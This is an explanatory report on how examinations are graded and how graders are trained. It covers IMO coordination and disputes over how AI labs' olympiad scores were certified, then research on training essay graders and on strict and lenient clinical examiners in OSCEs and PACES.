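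Coordinators also face social pressure. In the 2024 briefing, Imre Leader told them that team leaders who had a pleasant coordination would call it a good IMO even if the buses were late and the food was bad. That's sensible advice for a host, but it probably makes refusing a point harder.

The procedure also takes a lot of work. In 2025, according to Monash University, dozens of mathematicians worked through many thousands of pages in more than 50 languages in under three days. "Every single mark is a negotiation," said Daniel Mathews, deputy chair of the committee that prepared the problems. A large examination couldn't hold a meeting about every response. The 2017 NAEP writing tests, for example, had about 850 responses for each grader.

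### AI solutions and the official standard

AI developers have wanted IMO scores for their models. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions of two Google DeepMind systems in 2024, using the criteria for human contestants. The systems earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal, with full marks on four problems. One point of partial credit on either of the other two would have earned gold, so a medal can depend on how the grader applies the marking scheme.

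A few weeks before the 2025 contest, Myers pointed out on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, that the marking schemes used for human scripts aren't public (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He thought developers should already have been asking the organisers whether some coordinators could grade the AI scripts after the human ones, to allow a proper comparison. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that he had emailed the organisers.

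OpenAI announced a gold-medal score right after the closing ceremony, without waiting for the official graders, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Its experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, said that the model had worked under the same rules as the contestants and that three former IMO medallists had independently graded each proof (Himalaya Times, 2025).

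Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday. In a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" its results. He added that the company had waited because the IMO Board had asked AI labs to hold off until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI responded that his company had spoken to an IMO board member before making its own announcement. According to Dawn (2025), Google also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and said graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

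OpenAI had a reasonable case. Both companies published their solutions, so any mathematician could check them, and a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who grades it. Dolinar himself said correct proofs are valid whoever writes them, according to Particle News' *Google and OpenAI claim unofficial gold at Math Olympiad prompting benchmarking debate*. Three independent graders are also a good safeguard against one person's oversight. The secret rules for partial credit hardly matter, because a complete proof earns 7 under any sensible scheme.

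The marking scheme and the experience of applying it would matter if one of the proofs had a small gap. The lowest gold-medal score that year was 35, so losing one point on any of the five problems would have put the model below gold. Former medallists can judge whether a proof is sound, but without that scheme and experience they can't be sure whether the coordinators would have deducted a point for an unexplained step. Chen's experience with leaders in 2025 shows that a scheme's strictness can surprise expert mathematicians. OpenAI's graders could support the claim that the model had solved five problems, but they couldn't award an official score.

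A volunteer who helped grade the contest objected to the companies' behaviour more generally in *IMO 2025* (2025). One company made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At a dinner just after the closing ceremony, employees of another brought laptops over to graders and asked them to grade its model's solutions on the spot. The volunteer called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from grading through channels that everyone in charge has endorsed. A coordinator at a dinner can say whether a proof looks right, but cannot compare it with other scripts or settle a doubtful point with the problem captain.

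Google's result had better support than that, since Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score. But without a published procedure, outsiders couldn't tell how closely the grading had followed ordinary coordination. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl also quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies had used, whether humans had been involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. She adds that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best, which is like letting a group of students work separately and hand in only their strongest answer. However accurately graders mark the submitted script, they can't tell from it how many others the model discarded.

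Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, warned against simple comparisons between teams that had chosen their own test methods, The Sizzle reported. Companies could also choose whether to announce a result, whereas the IMO publishes students' scores even when they are low. Chen thought that comparing medals was more distracting than helpful. In 2025 the first five problems were unusually accessible and the sixth was extremely hard, so 45 contestants tied on 35 points. The score was a poor guide to how a model would do on problems of intermediate difficulty.

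In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their AI models had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved the same score of 42 (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, 2026). Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of three in its family (Richard Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and they had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers received the AI solutions for grading. It described its result as the first perfect score by a large language model under the IMO's "official judging process".

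This was closer to what Myers had proposed a year earlier, though the company that described the process had a result to promote. AFP also reported that the investor Deedy Das had given the problems to four other leading models and that all four scored 42. Das's test is good evidence of how far AI had come, but it can't be said to meet the official standard.

Once several models solve every problem, partial credit no longer separates them, and the test conditions matter more than the marking scheme. The volunteer grader had asked for an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish those conditions. The IMO's 2026 regulations don't mention AI entries, although they do specify that deputy leaders who sit the exam won't count as contestants. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a separate competition, has a 2026 track for AI models. Its *Rules & Format* covers who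 may enter and how the organisers evaluate and rank the models and publish the results.

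## Teaching graders to use the rubric and anchors

Essay panels finish range-finding with a set of scored responses, but most graders didn't take part, so a trainer has to teach them the standard. Experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how much training improves grading.

### A training session

NAEP trains its graders in teams of 10 to 12, each with a trainer and a supervisor. According to NCES, all teams first hear a general talk about scoring rules, expected speed and agreement, bias, and what to expect from students of that age. Each team then learns one question at a time. The trainer reads aloud the question and the rubric's description of each score, then goes through the anchors. Reading the question aloud is useful even for experts, because they can easily grade the question they would have asked instead of the one the students answered.

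Trainees then score the first practice set without consulting each other. The trainer counts how many gave each paper a 1, a 2 and so on, and may ask someone to explain a score. The trainer announces and discusses the consensus score only after this, as NCES describes. The team finishes discussing the first set before starting the second, so trainees can apply what they learned from their mistakes.

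The number of graders who make an error helps the trainer find its cause. If one grader in eleven gives a 2 to a paper with a consensus score of 3, that grader has probably misunderstood something. If eight of the eleven do, the trainer may have explained a rule badly or the panel may have left it out of the rubric. Trainers and supervisors keep notes on the decisions they make in these discussions.

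AP graders now do much of this training on their own. ETS's *Frequently Asked Questions About General AP Reading Information* lists self-paced modules, benchmark responses, and practice scoring with written feedback that gives the subject leaders' reasons. A scoring leader then coaches each grader individually, based on the results. Graders can repeat any part of the training during the reading.

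### One practice response and its feedback

In an invented example, a test for 15-year-olds describes a town that made its buses free in January. By June, traffic in the centre had fallen by 10%, and the mayor concluded that the free buses were the cause. Students have to say how convincing this conclusion is.

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 4 | Explains how something else could have reduced traffic, and describes evidence that would help settle the question |
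| 3 | Explains how something else could have reduced traffic |
| 2 | Says that something else could have reduced traffic, but doesn't explain how |
| 1 | Gives an opinion of the conclusion, with no relevant reason |
| 0 | Blank or off-topic |

One student writes:

> The mayor might be wrong. A big office in the centre shut in March so all them people stopped driving in. There could of been less traffic even if nobody took the bus.

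A trainee gives this a 2 and notes that it is short, has grammatical mistakes and offers only one reason. The consensus score is 3. Useful feedback would be:

> The student explains how traffic could have fallen without the free buses: the office closed, so its staff stopped driving in. That earns a 3, because one explanation is enough and the rubric doesn't take off points for length or grammar. It doesn't earn a 4 because the student doesn't suggest any evidence, such as passenger numbers, that would show whether drivers had switched to the bus.

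If the trainer said only that the 2 was too harsh, the trainee might add a point to the next short answer regardless of its content. The trainer could help by showing the trainee an anchor that scores 2, such as "Lots of things could have changed since January", and then a long, fluent response that also deserves a 2. A trainee who gives the long response a 3 is still grading the style.

### Warning graders about typical errors

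Trainers can also teach graders about common grading errors. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) reviews experiments from the 1970s in which psychologists tried this with people who rated employees or university teachers. In a 1978 study by Bernardin, 80 students received either an hour of training, five minutes of it or none. The training defined leniency, halo and central tendency, showed graphs of each and let the students practise spotting them. Students who had more training showed these patterns less often when they rated their own instructors.

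Bernardin hadn't tested whether the ratings were more accurate. Bernardin and Pence did so in 1980, randomly assigning 72 undergraduates to three groups. One group learned about leniency and halo, another studied the qualities they would be rating, with examples of low, middling and high performance on each, and the third had no training. The students all rated two instructors on 13 qualities, using a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of an independent group. The students who had learned about leniency and halo showed less of both than the others, but their ratings were the least accurate, worse even than those of the untrained students.

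A warning can have this effect because a suspicious pattern is sometimes correct. The warning teaches graders what their scores should look like as a set, but not how to recognise the score an essay deserves. Suppose an essay deserves a 4 for each of ideas, organisation and style. A grader who has just heard about halo may distrust the three identical scores and change them to 4, 3 and 5, which removes the halo pattern but makes two of the scores wrong. A grader who has heard about leniency may similarly mark down a batch of essays that really is good.

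The evidence that warnings do harm is weaker than the evidence that they don't help. Raczynski notes that Bernardin and Pence did not explain why the independent group's ratings should count as correct. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on video. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, while accuracy training improved it. Raczynski reports that in the version published in 1984, the group with only accuracy training did best, so adding the warnings brought no benefit.

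The old measures of rating errors are also poor indicators of accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, which pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of 0.05 between the two. Those measures used only the pattern of the ratings, so a high average counted as leniency even if the people rated had done well. Mean signed deviation avoids this problem by comparing each score with a consensus score.

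### Learning a standard from scored examples

Psychologists call the alternative *frame-of-reference training*. Trainees study scored examples to learn what each level of performance looks like, practise scoring new ones and hear how their scores compare with the experts'. Essay-scoring programmes do much the same with anchors and practice sets.

Woehr and Huffcutt's (1994) meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared frame-of-reference training with error training and two other methods, one that taught raters the qualities to be judged and one that taught them to observe behaviour carefully. Raczynski reports that the analysis covered 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. However, most of the studies were about ratings of job performance, and several of the best known used undergraduates as raters. Trained graders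 of essays or proofs have usually spent years judging such work, so they may have less to learn.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. It confirmed that the method works, but the gain depended on how accuracy was measured. Borman's differential accuracy was among the measures that improved most. It is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores across the people rated, and correlations don't register severity, as the earlier example of the severe grader showed. The training may therefore be better at teaching people to tell good work from bad than at getting them to give the same scores.

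Practice may matter more than the explanation before it. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, compared the components of frame-of-reference training against an unusually demanding control condition. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on those ratings improved their accuracy further. Instruction in the standard increased agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate.

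One experiment tested a training session that was almost entirely practice. Researchers recruited 48 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to score essays from a college-level test on a six-point scale. None had substantial grading experience. The rubric and benchmarks were on the screen, but participants typically spent less than five minutes on them before scoring 20 essays. They learned the correct score after each essay. The whole session took 32 minutes on average.

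Eighteen people passed the accuracy threshold, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays. The researchers compared them with 16 experienced graders, who had each spent at least nine months on this kind of task and scored thousands of essays.

| | Newly trained (14) | Experienced (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the experienced graders' average score | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Spread of graders' average scores (standard deviation) | 0.23 | 0.30 |

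The experienced graders had an advantage on the first measure, since each had contributed to the average. On outside measures, the two groups' scores predicted the quality of another essay by the same writer, and results on a reading and reasoning test, about equally well. The new graders' scores depended less on essay length, which surprised the researchers because novices might be expected to rely on length.

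The result suggests that a programme can find competent graders among people without the usual background, provided it tests them. It doesn't show that half an hour of practice can replace months of experience. The researchers dropped 30 of the 48 participants for scoring too inaccurately, so some of the 14 who remained may have been good judges of writing before they began. The researchers also didn't test participants before training or include a similar group that received no feedback.

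### Studying alone or with a group

Group discussion takes more time, but it lets trainees hear several explanations of the same score and lets a trainer correct a misunderstanding before it spreads. Raczynski expected discussion to make graders more accurate and tested this on a practice writing test for tenth-graders in the US state of Georgia.

Four experts had independently scored about 175 essays, and Raczynski used only those on which at least three of them agreed. He randomly assigned 66 graders to six groups of 11, each with its own trainer. All of them studied the same 18 anchors and ten practice essays for each of four criteria: ideas, organisation, style and conventions. For each criterion, three groups met to discuss the anchors and met again to discuss the practice essays. Graders in the other three groups worked alone, read the written explanation after scoring each practice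 essay and had two individual meetings with a trainer. The 62 graders who finished then scored the same 50 essays.

Graders matched the experts' score exactly 71% to 76% of the time, depending on the criterion, with no overall difference between the training methods. Converted from the statistical model into percentages, the estimated gap between the methods was about 0.2 percentage points for ideas, 0.5 for organisation and 1.4 for style. The margins of error allow a real difference of perhaps four points in either direction. Raczynski calculated that the experiment had only a 20% chance of detecting a small effect.

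The choice of essay made a bigger difference. For ideas, graders who had studied alone were accurate about 79% of the time on essays that all four experts had scored alike, but only 63% of the time when one expert had disagreed. Raczynski expected discussion to help with these harder essays, but for organisation it seemed to do the opposite. Graders from the discussion groups were slightly more accurate on the clear essays, but their accuracy fell more on the disputed ones. This result was only just statistically significant and didn't appear for ideas or style, so it may be chance. Still, it doesn't support choosing discussion as a way to prepare graders for difficult cases.

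All 66 graders had worked on at least one earlier scoring project, and all received training. The experiment can therefore compare two ways of teaching experienced graders, but it can't show how much either group learned.

### When examples and meetings made no difference

Baird, Greatorex and Bell tested whether British examiners needed the examples and meetings. *What makes marking reliable*, published by AQA, one of England's examination boards, reports that neither improved the reliability of marking. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) gives more detail. Both experiments involved examiners for the GCSE, the qualification that pupils in England take at 16. The marking schemes divided the marks into bands, each with a description of the work that belonged in it.

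In the first experiment, all the English examiners had the marking scheme. Some received no example scripts, some received scripts from the middle of each band, and others received scripts that had only just made it into each band. The example scripts came with the principal examiner's marks and reasons. The average size of the gap between an examiner's marks and the principal examiner's did not differ significantly among the groups.

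Examiners who had seen scripts from the middle of each band marked more strictly than the others. The average size of the gap couldn't have shown this, because it ignores whether marks were too high or too low. Perhaps the stricter examiners took a typical script as the minimum for its band, and so moved weaker but acceptable work down to the band below.

The other experiment tested the effect of meetings. History examiners marked a sample of scripts, then attended one of two kinds of meeting or none. In one kind, the principal examiner decided how to interpret the marking scheme. In the other, the examiners discussed it and decided together. All the examiners had the marking scheme and example scripts. When they marked a second sample, those who had attended a meeting agreed with one another no more closely than those who hadn't.

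The examiners valued the meetings anyway. Of the 45 who took part, 35 returned a questionnaire on which they rated the usefulness of each part of the process from 1 to 7. The marking scheme and the meeting both averaged 6.25, ahead of example scripts at 5.40 and discussion with other examiners at 5.17. Eighteen examiners called the meeting essential, and one reported marking "more consistently and with more confidence" afterwards. Examiners may well have gained confidence, a sense of belonging to a team and answers to their questions without becoming more consistent. Those benefits are reasonable grounds for holding a meeting, but graders' satisfaction is not evidence of their accuracy.

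Greatorex and colleagues don't conclude that meetings are useless. The history examiners had marked a different paper from the same examination the previous summer, and many of the habits they learned would have carried over. The marking scheme may have been clear enough to standardise the marking by itself, or the answers may have fitted its bands unusually well. The groups were also small, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. The history experiment also measured agreement between examiners, not accuracy.

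### Why the experiments disagree

Training helps graders most when they don't yet know the standard. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking describes experiments by Powers and Kubota in which graders scored essays before and after training. The inexperienced graders improved most, although several were as accurate as the experienced ones before training. In a 1998 study by Weigle, eight novices were less consistent than eight experienced graders before training and about equally consistent afterwards. The British examiners, by contrast, already knew the examination. AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for England's examinations regulator, describes a later experiment with history GCSE scripts that produced only modest gains. The researchers suggested that the marking was already too good to improve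 much.

Experience can't be the whole explanation, though. Meadows and Billington also report a 1962 study in which 19 English examiners marked the same script during a live examination, ten days after a briefing. Their marks ranged from 24% to 54%, so the briefing had plainly not given them a common standard.

How much training graders need depends partly on the rubric. If a physics question has a definite answer and the marking scheme lists the steps, there is little left to teach. Meadows and Billington report an average correlation of 0.94 among six examiners who marked 15 physics papers, while correlations among ten examiners of English compositions in West Africa ranged from 0.51 to 0.76. A clear rubric can also make training more effective. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024) found that undergraduates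 could reach and maintain substantial agreement with an instructor, especially when they had both proper training and a good rubric.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily make a rubric clearer. AlphaPlus describes an English test for 14-year-olds whose markers had four kinds of guidance: the skills each question was meant to test, possible content, descriptions of each level and example responses. The markers relied mainly on the level descriptions, sometimes checked them against the examples, and remained unsure about several important points. Explaining one principle and applying it to ten responses may help markers more than giving them another page of rules.

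The experiments also measured different things. After Weigle's training, graders became more consistent in their own scoring but still differed in severity, so whether the training counts as a success can depend on which of the two is measured. Other studies of language examiners have also found that differences in severity persist. A randomised trial with 47 surgeons (Maniar, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*) found no significant effect of frame-of-reference training on the assessment of surgical skills. Graders' opinions of their training are no substitute for these measures. AlphaPlus cites at least one study in which the markers who benefited from training disliked it and those who didn't benefit liked it.

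Even a programme with experienced graders should check whether its training examples cover the kinds of work they will grade. In an experiment that AlphaPlus summarises, graders of spoken English who spoke Indian languages received one of two versions of the same training. Those whose version included more recordings of native speakers of Indian languages graded significantly better. The rubric and general method were the same in both versions, so the gain came from the choice of examples.

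AlphaPlus concludes that the evidence about which features of training improve accuracy is "neither coherent nor strong". A programme can get better evidence about its own training by having graders score a few responses before the session and an equally difficult set afterwards. If graders were already accurate before the session, the trainer can shorten it. If they were inaccurate both times, more practice on the same examples may not help, and the panel should look again at the rubric.

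## Whether training corrects strict and lenient clinical examiners

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move around a circuit of stations and do a short task at each one, such as examining a patient's heart or explaining a treatment to an actor. An examiner at each station scores them on the spot, and nobody can regrade a performance that wasn't filmed.

Each examiner also sees only some of the candidates. A large medical school may run several circuits at once, with the same stations but different examiners. If candidates average 18 points on one circuit and 20 on another, either the first group was weaker or its examiners were stricter. The scores alone can't show which, as *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (2024) points out. A candidate near the pass mark could fail on one circuit with a performance that would pass on the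 other.

### How much depends on the examiner

A 1974 study presented early statistical evidence that an examiner was a "hawk", or strict marker. It covered the clinical examination for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the UK, a postgraduate qualification for doctors. Of the 367 candidates examined by "Examiner X", 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of all other candidates. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006) describe this case in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*. They then measure the severity of every examiner in the examination's successor, PACES, using 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004.

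PACES suits this kind of study because two examiners watch each encounter and mark it without conferring. Both see the same candidate and patient and hear the same words, so an examiner who consistently gives lower marks than the other is stricter. If A has examined with B, and B with C, the researchers can also compare A with C through B. They put all the examiners on one scale using a many-facet Rasch model, the kind that Popp and colleagues used for children's writing.

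Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variation in marks, differences between examiners for 12% and differences between stations for 1%. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates and 0.33 for examiners. A candidate with an even chance of getting a Pass rather than a Fail from an average examiner would have about a 34% chance with an examiner two standard deviations stricter, and a 66% chance with one two standard deviations more lenient.

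That is a big difference for one mark, but PACES candidates get 14 marks from ten examiners. If the colleges assign examiners at random, the average severity a candidate faces has a standard deviation of only about 0.11, a third of the figure for individual examiners. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* (2013), a later study of PACES, gives this averaging as one reason why hawks and doves had little effect on results. When McManus and colleagues adjusted the marks for severity, 263 candidates who had failed would have passed and 156 who had passed would have failed, together about 4% of the total.

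The 12% leaves out some of the ways examiners can differ, because the model gives each examiner a single level of severity. It can't represent an examiner who is strict about communication but lenient about physical examination. Other examinations have produced far worse figures. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (2020) reports on a 2008 study of a communication skills OSCE in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability for only 10%.

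Most OSCEs don't have two examiners at each station, so researchers need another way to compare groups of examiners. For *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (2021), Yeates, Moult and colleagues filmed a few students at every station of a real examination. Examiners scored their live students as usual and then four films of their own station. Because every group had scored the same films, the researchers could compare groups that had no live students in common. Students of equal ability would have averaged 18.6 out of 27 with the strictest group and 20.5 with the most lenient. Adjusting for these differences changed the pass or fail result for up to 16% of students, depending on where the pass mark was.

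In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) used the method at two sites of one medical school's examination. The two sites hardly differed on average. Adjustment moved 27% of students up or down the ranking by at least a tenth of the class but changed only one student's pass or fail result. How much a strict group of examiners lowers pass rates therefore depends heavily on how many students are close to the pass mark.

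### Trials of examiner training

In 1980, Newble, Hoare and Sheldrake had 18 examiners use checklists to score films of students examining the nerves of a patient's legs. One group then had no training, and another had a 30-minute session on the marking criteria and what counted as adequate performance. A third had the same session plus two hours analysing and discussing a filmed performance. All of them scored the films again two months later. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, report that training didn't significantly improve agreement, but that any benefit might have worn off in two months. With about six examiners in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

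Two later randomised trials tested training for doctors who assess residents, qualified doctors who are training in a specialty. *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that Holmboe and colleagues' training in 2004 made assessors stricter but hardly changed the range of their scores, and that Cook and colleagues found no significant effect in 2009. Cook and colleagues assigned 31 clinic teachers to attend a workshop either straight away or after the final test. The workshop covered common rating errors, careful observation and frame-of-reference training. Four weeks later, ratings of filmed encounters were less reliable among those who had attended (intraclass correlation 0.43) than among those still waiting (0.53), though the difference wasn't significant.

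The workshop did raise confidence, from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale, among the 52 teachers who eventually took part. The intraclass correlation for their ratings of real encounters also rose, from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after. However, that comparison had no untrained group, and the typical size of the measurement error stayed about the same.

Thampy and colleagues found 20 studies of training for OSCEs and similar examinations, with mixed results. In a 2014 study, 21 doctors scored films of 242 students, and those who had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier were stricter than the others but no more accurate. In a 2023 study, 36 physiotherapists scored three films and then either had the marking criteria explained to them or spent two 90-minute sessions discussing the films online. The discussion group was more accurate on new films, immediately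 and a month later, although examiners who had been accurate at the start did not improve. The review didn't formally assess the quality of the studies, so counting favourable and unfavourable results wouldn't mean much.

### Thirty-five minutes before the examination

In 2026, Yeates, Edwards and colleagues published the largest trial in the review. They thought earlier training might have failed because it used general examples and took place weeks before the examination, so their training used films of the station that examiners were about to score. The trial involved 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools, and the station was an asthma consultation scored out of 27.

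Examiners in the training group scored two filmed performances, one excellent and one borderline. After each, they read an expert panel's score and reasons. They then discussed both films for ten minutes. The exercise took about 35 minutes, after which they scored two test films, one good and one borderline. The control group scored the test films first and did the exercise afterwards.

Training did not bring examiners' scores closer together. The median distance from the group's average score was 3.0 points with training and 2.5 without, not a significant difference. Trained examiners were slightly more confident that their scores would match other people's.

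The most encouraging result was that 37% of the trained examiners failed the borderline test film, which the panel had judged a narrow fail, compared with 21% of the others. Yeates and colleagues conclude that the training clarified where the threshold lay. But trained examiners also failed the good performance more often (11% compared with 6%). That difference could easily be chance, but it may mean that training mostly made examiners readier to fail people. Across the two films, trained examiners made the correct decision 63% of the time and the others 58%, which was also not a significant difference.

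The panel itself disagreed about the borderline film. Even after discussion, its 11 members gave final scores from 10 to 21, and the researchers used the average of 15. Examiners in the trial averaged 18. A range-finding panel for essays would probably have discarded a response it disagreed about this much. The training moved some examiners towards the panel's standard, but it's hard to say the others were wrong.

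Yeates and colleagues also report that training helped outliers, the examiners whose first score was more than about three points from the average. On the borderline film, trained outliers were a median of 3.0 points from the average and untrained ones 4.7. However, trained examiners' first score came from a practice film, while untrained examiners' came from a test film. Some untrained examiners were therefore classed as outliers based on a score that apparently also counted in the results, which would make their group look worse even if the training did nothing. A fairer test would have everyone score the same extra film before the groups separated.

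### Why the effects are weak

The training may have been too short. In 2023, Kogan and colleagues ran a randomised trial with six hours of training over three months, starting with in-person workshops and continuing with shorter ones online. Yeates and colleagues describe the result as a moderate reduction in variability and suggest that the total amount of training may matter more than its timing. But Kogan's trial was about assessing doctors in the workplace, where conditions differ from those in examinations. Among the examination studies, Thampy and colleagues found no consistent link between the length of training and its results. After a three-day programme in Tanzania, examiners often graded performances meant to be excellent as average.

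Severity may also be a habit that a workshop can't easily change. McManus and colleagues estimated it separately for an earlier and a later set of PACES examinations, with different candidates and pairs of examiners. Among the 157 examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.60. The true correlation must be higher, because both estimates contain error. Strict examiners therefore tended to stay strict, even though the colleges trained and monitored them. This doesn't prove that severity is fixed, because nobody in the study was trying to change it. The researchers did not find that age or sex explained it. Examiners who had seen more candidates were slightly stricter, but this may be because strict people volunteer more often.

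Examiners may also have different ideas of what a competent doctor does. In 2009, Kogan, Conforti and colleagues had 44 teachers of internal medicine watch and rate six staged consultations to learn what shapes these judgements (*Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*). Thampy and colleagues draw on related research to suggest that examiners notice different things, are unsure of the criteria and combine what they notice in their own ways. McManus and colleagues mention that some examiners want as many candidates as possible to pass, while others mainly want to protect patients. An examiner who fails a candidate to protect patients won't necessarily change their mind because a panel disagreed. In interviews with 16 examiners who had seen filmed benchmarks, some accepted the panel's score and others dismissed it, especially if they found the reasons unconvincing.

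This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the persistence of severity and the mixed effects of examples. It also suggests that clearer criteria might help. Homer and Ababei (2026), in *Evidencing improvement in examiner calibration in OSCEs*, looked for evidence of this in PLAB 2, a 16-station examination for doctors from abroad who want to work in Britain's National Health Service. They compared pairs of examiners who had scored the same station on different circuits, using 8,238 pairs from 382 stations. They then read the written materials for the ten stations where examiners had agreed most and the ten where they had agreed least.

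The stations with better agreement generally had more detailed materials. Many of the others had long used marking criteria that described only very good and very bad candidates. The examination's staff later added a description of an adequate candidate, which examiners need most when deciding whether somebody should pass. The stations with better agreement also had clearer scripts for the actors who played patients. If the actor on one circuit volunteers a symptom and the actor on the other waits to be asked, the two examiners may disagree only because they saw different consultations.

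The study can't prove that better materials caused the agreement. One person rated the materials and knew which stations had done well, and the choice of station explained only 1.5% of the variation in agreement. Still, rewriting a marking sheet helps every examiner who uses it, including those who skip the training.

### Training that makes everyone stricter

Several studies found that trained examiners gave lower scores or failed more candidates. That may be an improvement if the examiners had been too lenient, but it doesn't make them more alike. If training takes one point off everybody's scores, the gap between a strict examiner and a lenient one stays the same. If only half the examiners attend, training may even create a new difference between them and the rest.

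Telling each examiner how strict they are seems a more direct remedy. Homer and Ababei write that important questions remain about how such feedback affects the quality and consistency of marking. Examiners might overcorrect. An examiner who learns that their marks are half a point low might add a full point and become too lenient. They might also raise every candidate's marks when they had been harsh only on nervous ones.

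McManus and colleagues also object to feedback because it interferes with statistical adjustment. If the examination board knows from past data that an examiner marks half a point low, it can add half a point to correct for it. But if the examiner has since fixed the problem, the correction makes the marks half a point too high. The researchers therefore want examiners to carry on as they always have. This makes sense only if the board adjusts the marks, because otherwise nobody is trying to reduce a known unfairness to candidates.

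### Selecting, pairing and adjusting

If training doesn't change examiners much, a board could choose them more carefully. The case for this is strongest with inconsistent examiners, since no correction works for someone who is harsh one hour and generous the next. But PACES seems to have had few such examiners. Only 39 of its 1,259 examiners gave marks that departed from the model's predictions by more than the usual limit, and most of those 39 had seen 50 candidates or fewer, so some may have been unlucky rather than inconsistent.

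Removing hawks and doves is harder to justify. Severity in PACES followed roughly a bell curve, with no separate group of hawks, so any cut-off would be arbitrary. If the colleges had known everyone's severity exactly and dismissed the strictest 5% and the most lenient 5%, they would have lost about 126 examiners and reduced the standard deviation of severity from 0.33 to about 0.26. In practice they would also have dismissed some of the wrong people, because after 50 candidates the margin of error on an examiner's severity was about 0.37 in either direction, more than the standard deviation among examiners. A board that removes everyone far from the average also risks losing the few examiners who had noticed that the average was too lenient.

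McManus and colleagues prefer pairing a strict examiner with a lenient one, so that their errors roughly cancel. Candidates would keep their raw marks, which are easier to explain than adjusted ones. The board would need to know each examiner's severity in advance and find pairs who could attend the same centre on the same day. It would also have to pay for two examiners at each station. Some assessment specialists would rather spend that money on more stations with one examiner each, because a wider sample of tasks makes the total score more reliable. McManus and colleagues reply that paired examiners may take more care because they know their marks can be compared. The researchers add that they couldn't have measured severity with single examiners.

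Pairing also works only if the examiners mark independently. In the 1974 examination, the two examiners agreed on a joint mark. Candidates who met Examiner X did badly even though a second examiner was always present, so a confident hawk can evidently persuade a partner to be strict.

Adjusting the scores avoids most of these problems with rosters and dismissals, but a candidate who fails on an adjusted mark may reasonably ask why the examiners' own marks weren't good enough. Adjustment also needs data that may not be available in time. McManus and colleagues couldn't have adjusted a single sitting of PACES, because too few examiners had partners in common, and they judged that it took about three sittings to link all the examiners. Films solve the linking problem if enough examiners agree to score them. In the 2023 comparison not many did, and Yeates, Maluf and colleagues caution that this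 limits how far one can trust the adjusted scores. Adjustment, like agreement statistics, misses any error that the whole panel shares.

*Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* recommends a more modest use of films for large examinations that run at several sites. Examiners at every site score the films, and their scores are checked for large differences before the board releases any results. The board can then decide whether the differences are big enough to justify changing anyone's score.

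### Applying this to written work

The PACES results give good reason to expect that experienced graders of essays or proofs will also differ in severity, and that many will still differ after training, but they don't show by how much. The effect on candidates may be larger for written work if only one person grades each response, because no other graders' marks offset those of a strict grader. If graders varied as much as the PACES physicians, a candidate whose result rests on a single essay with one grader would face three times the spread in severity that a PACES candidate does.

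Supervisors of written grading can do more about severity, however. They can give every grader the same 20 essays and estimate severity in an afternoon, while McManus and colleagues needed years of examinations. They can also check whether feedback has worked and, if it hasn't, have someone regrade the essays. This weakens the argument against telling graders about their severity, because the supervisor can replace an outdated correction with a new one.

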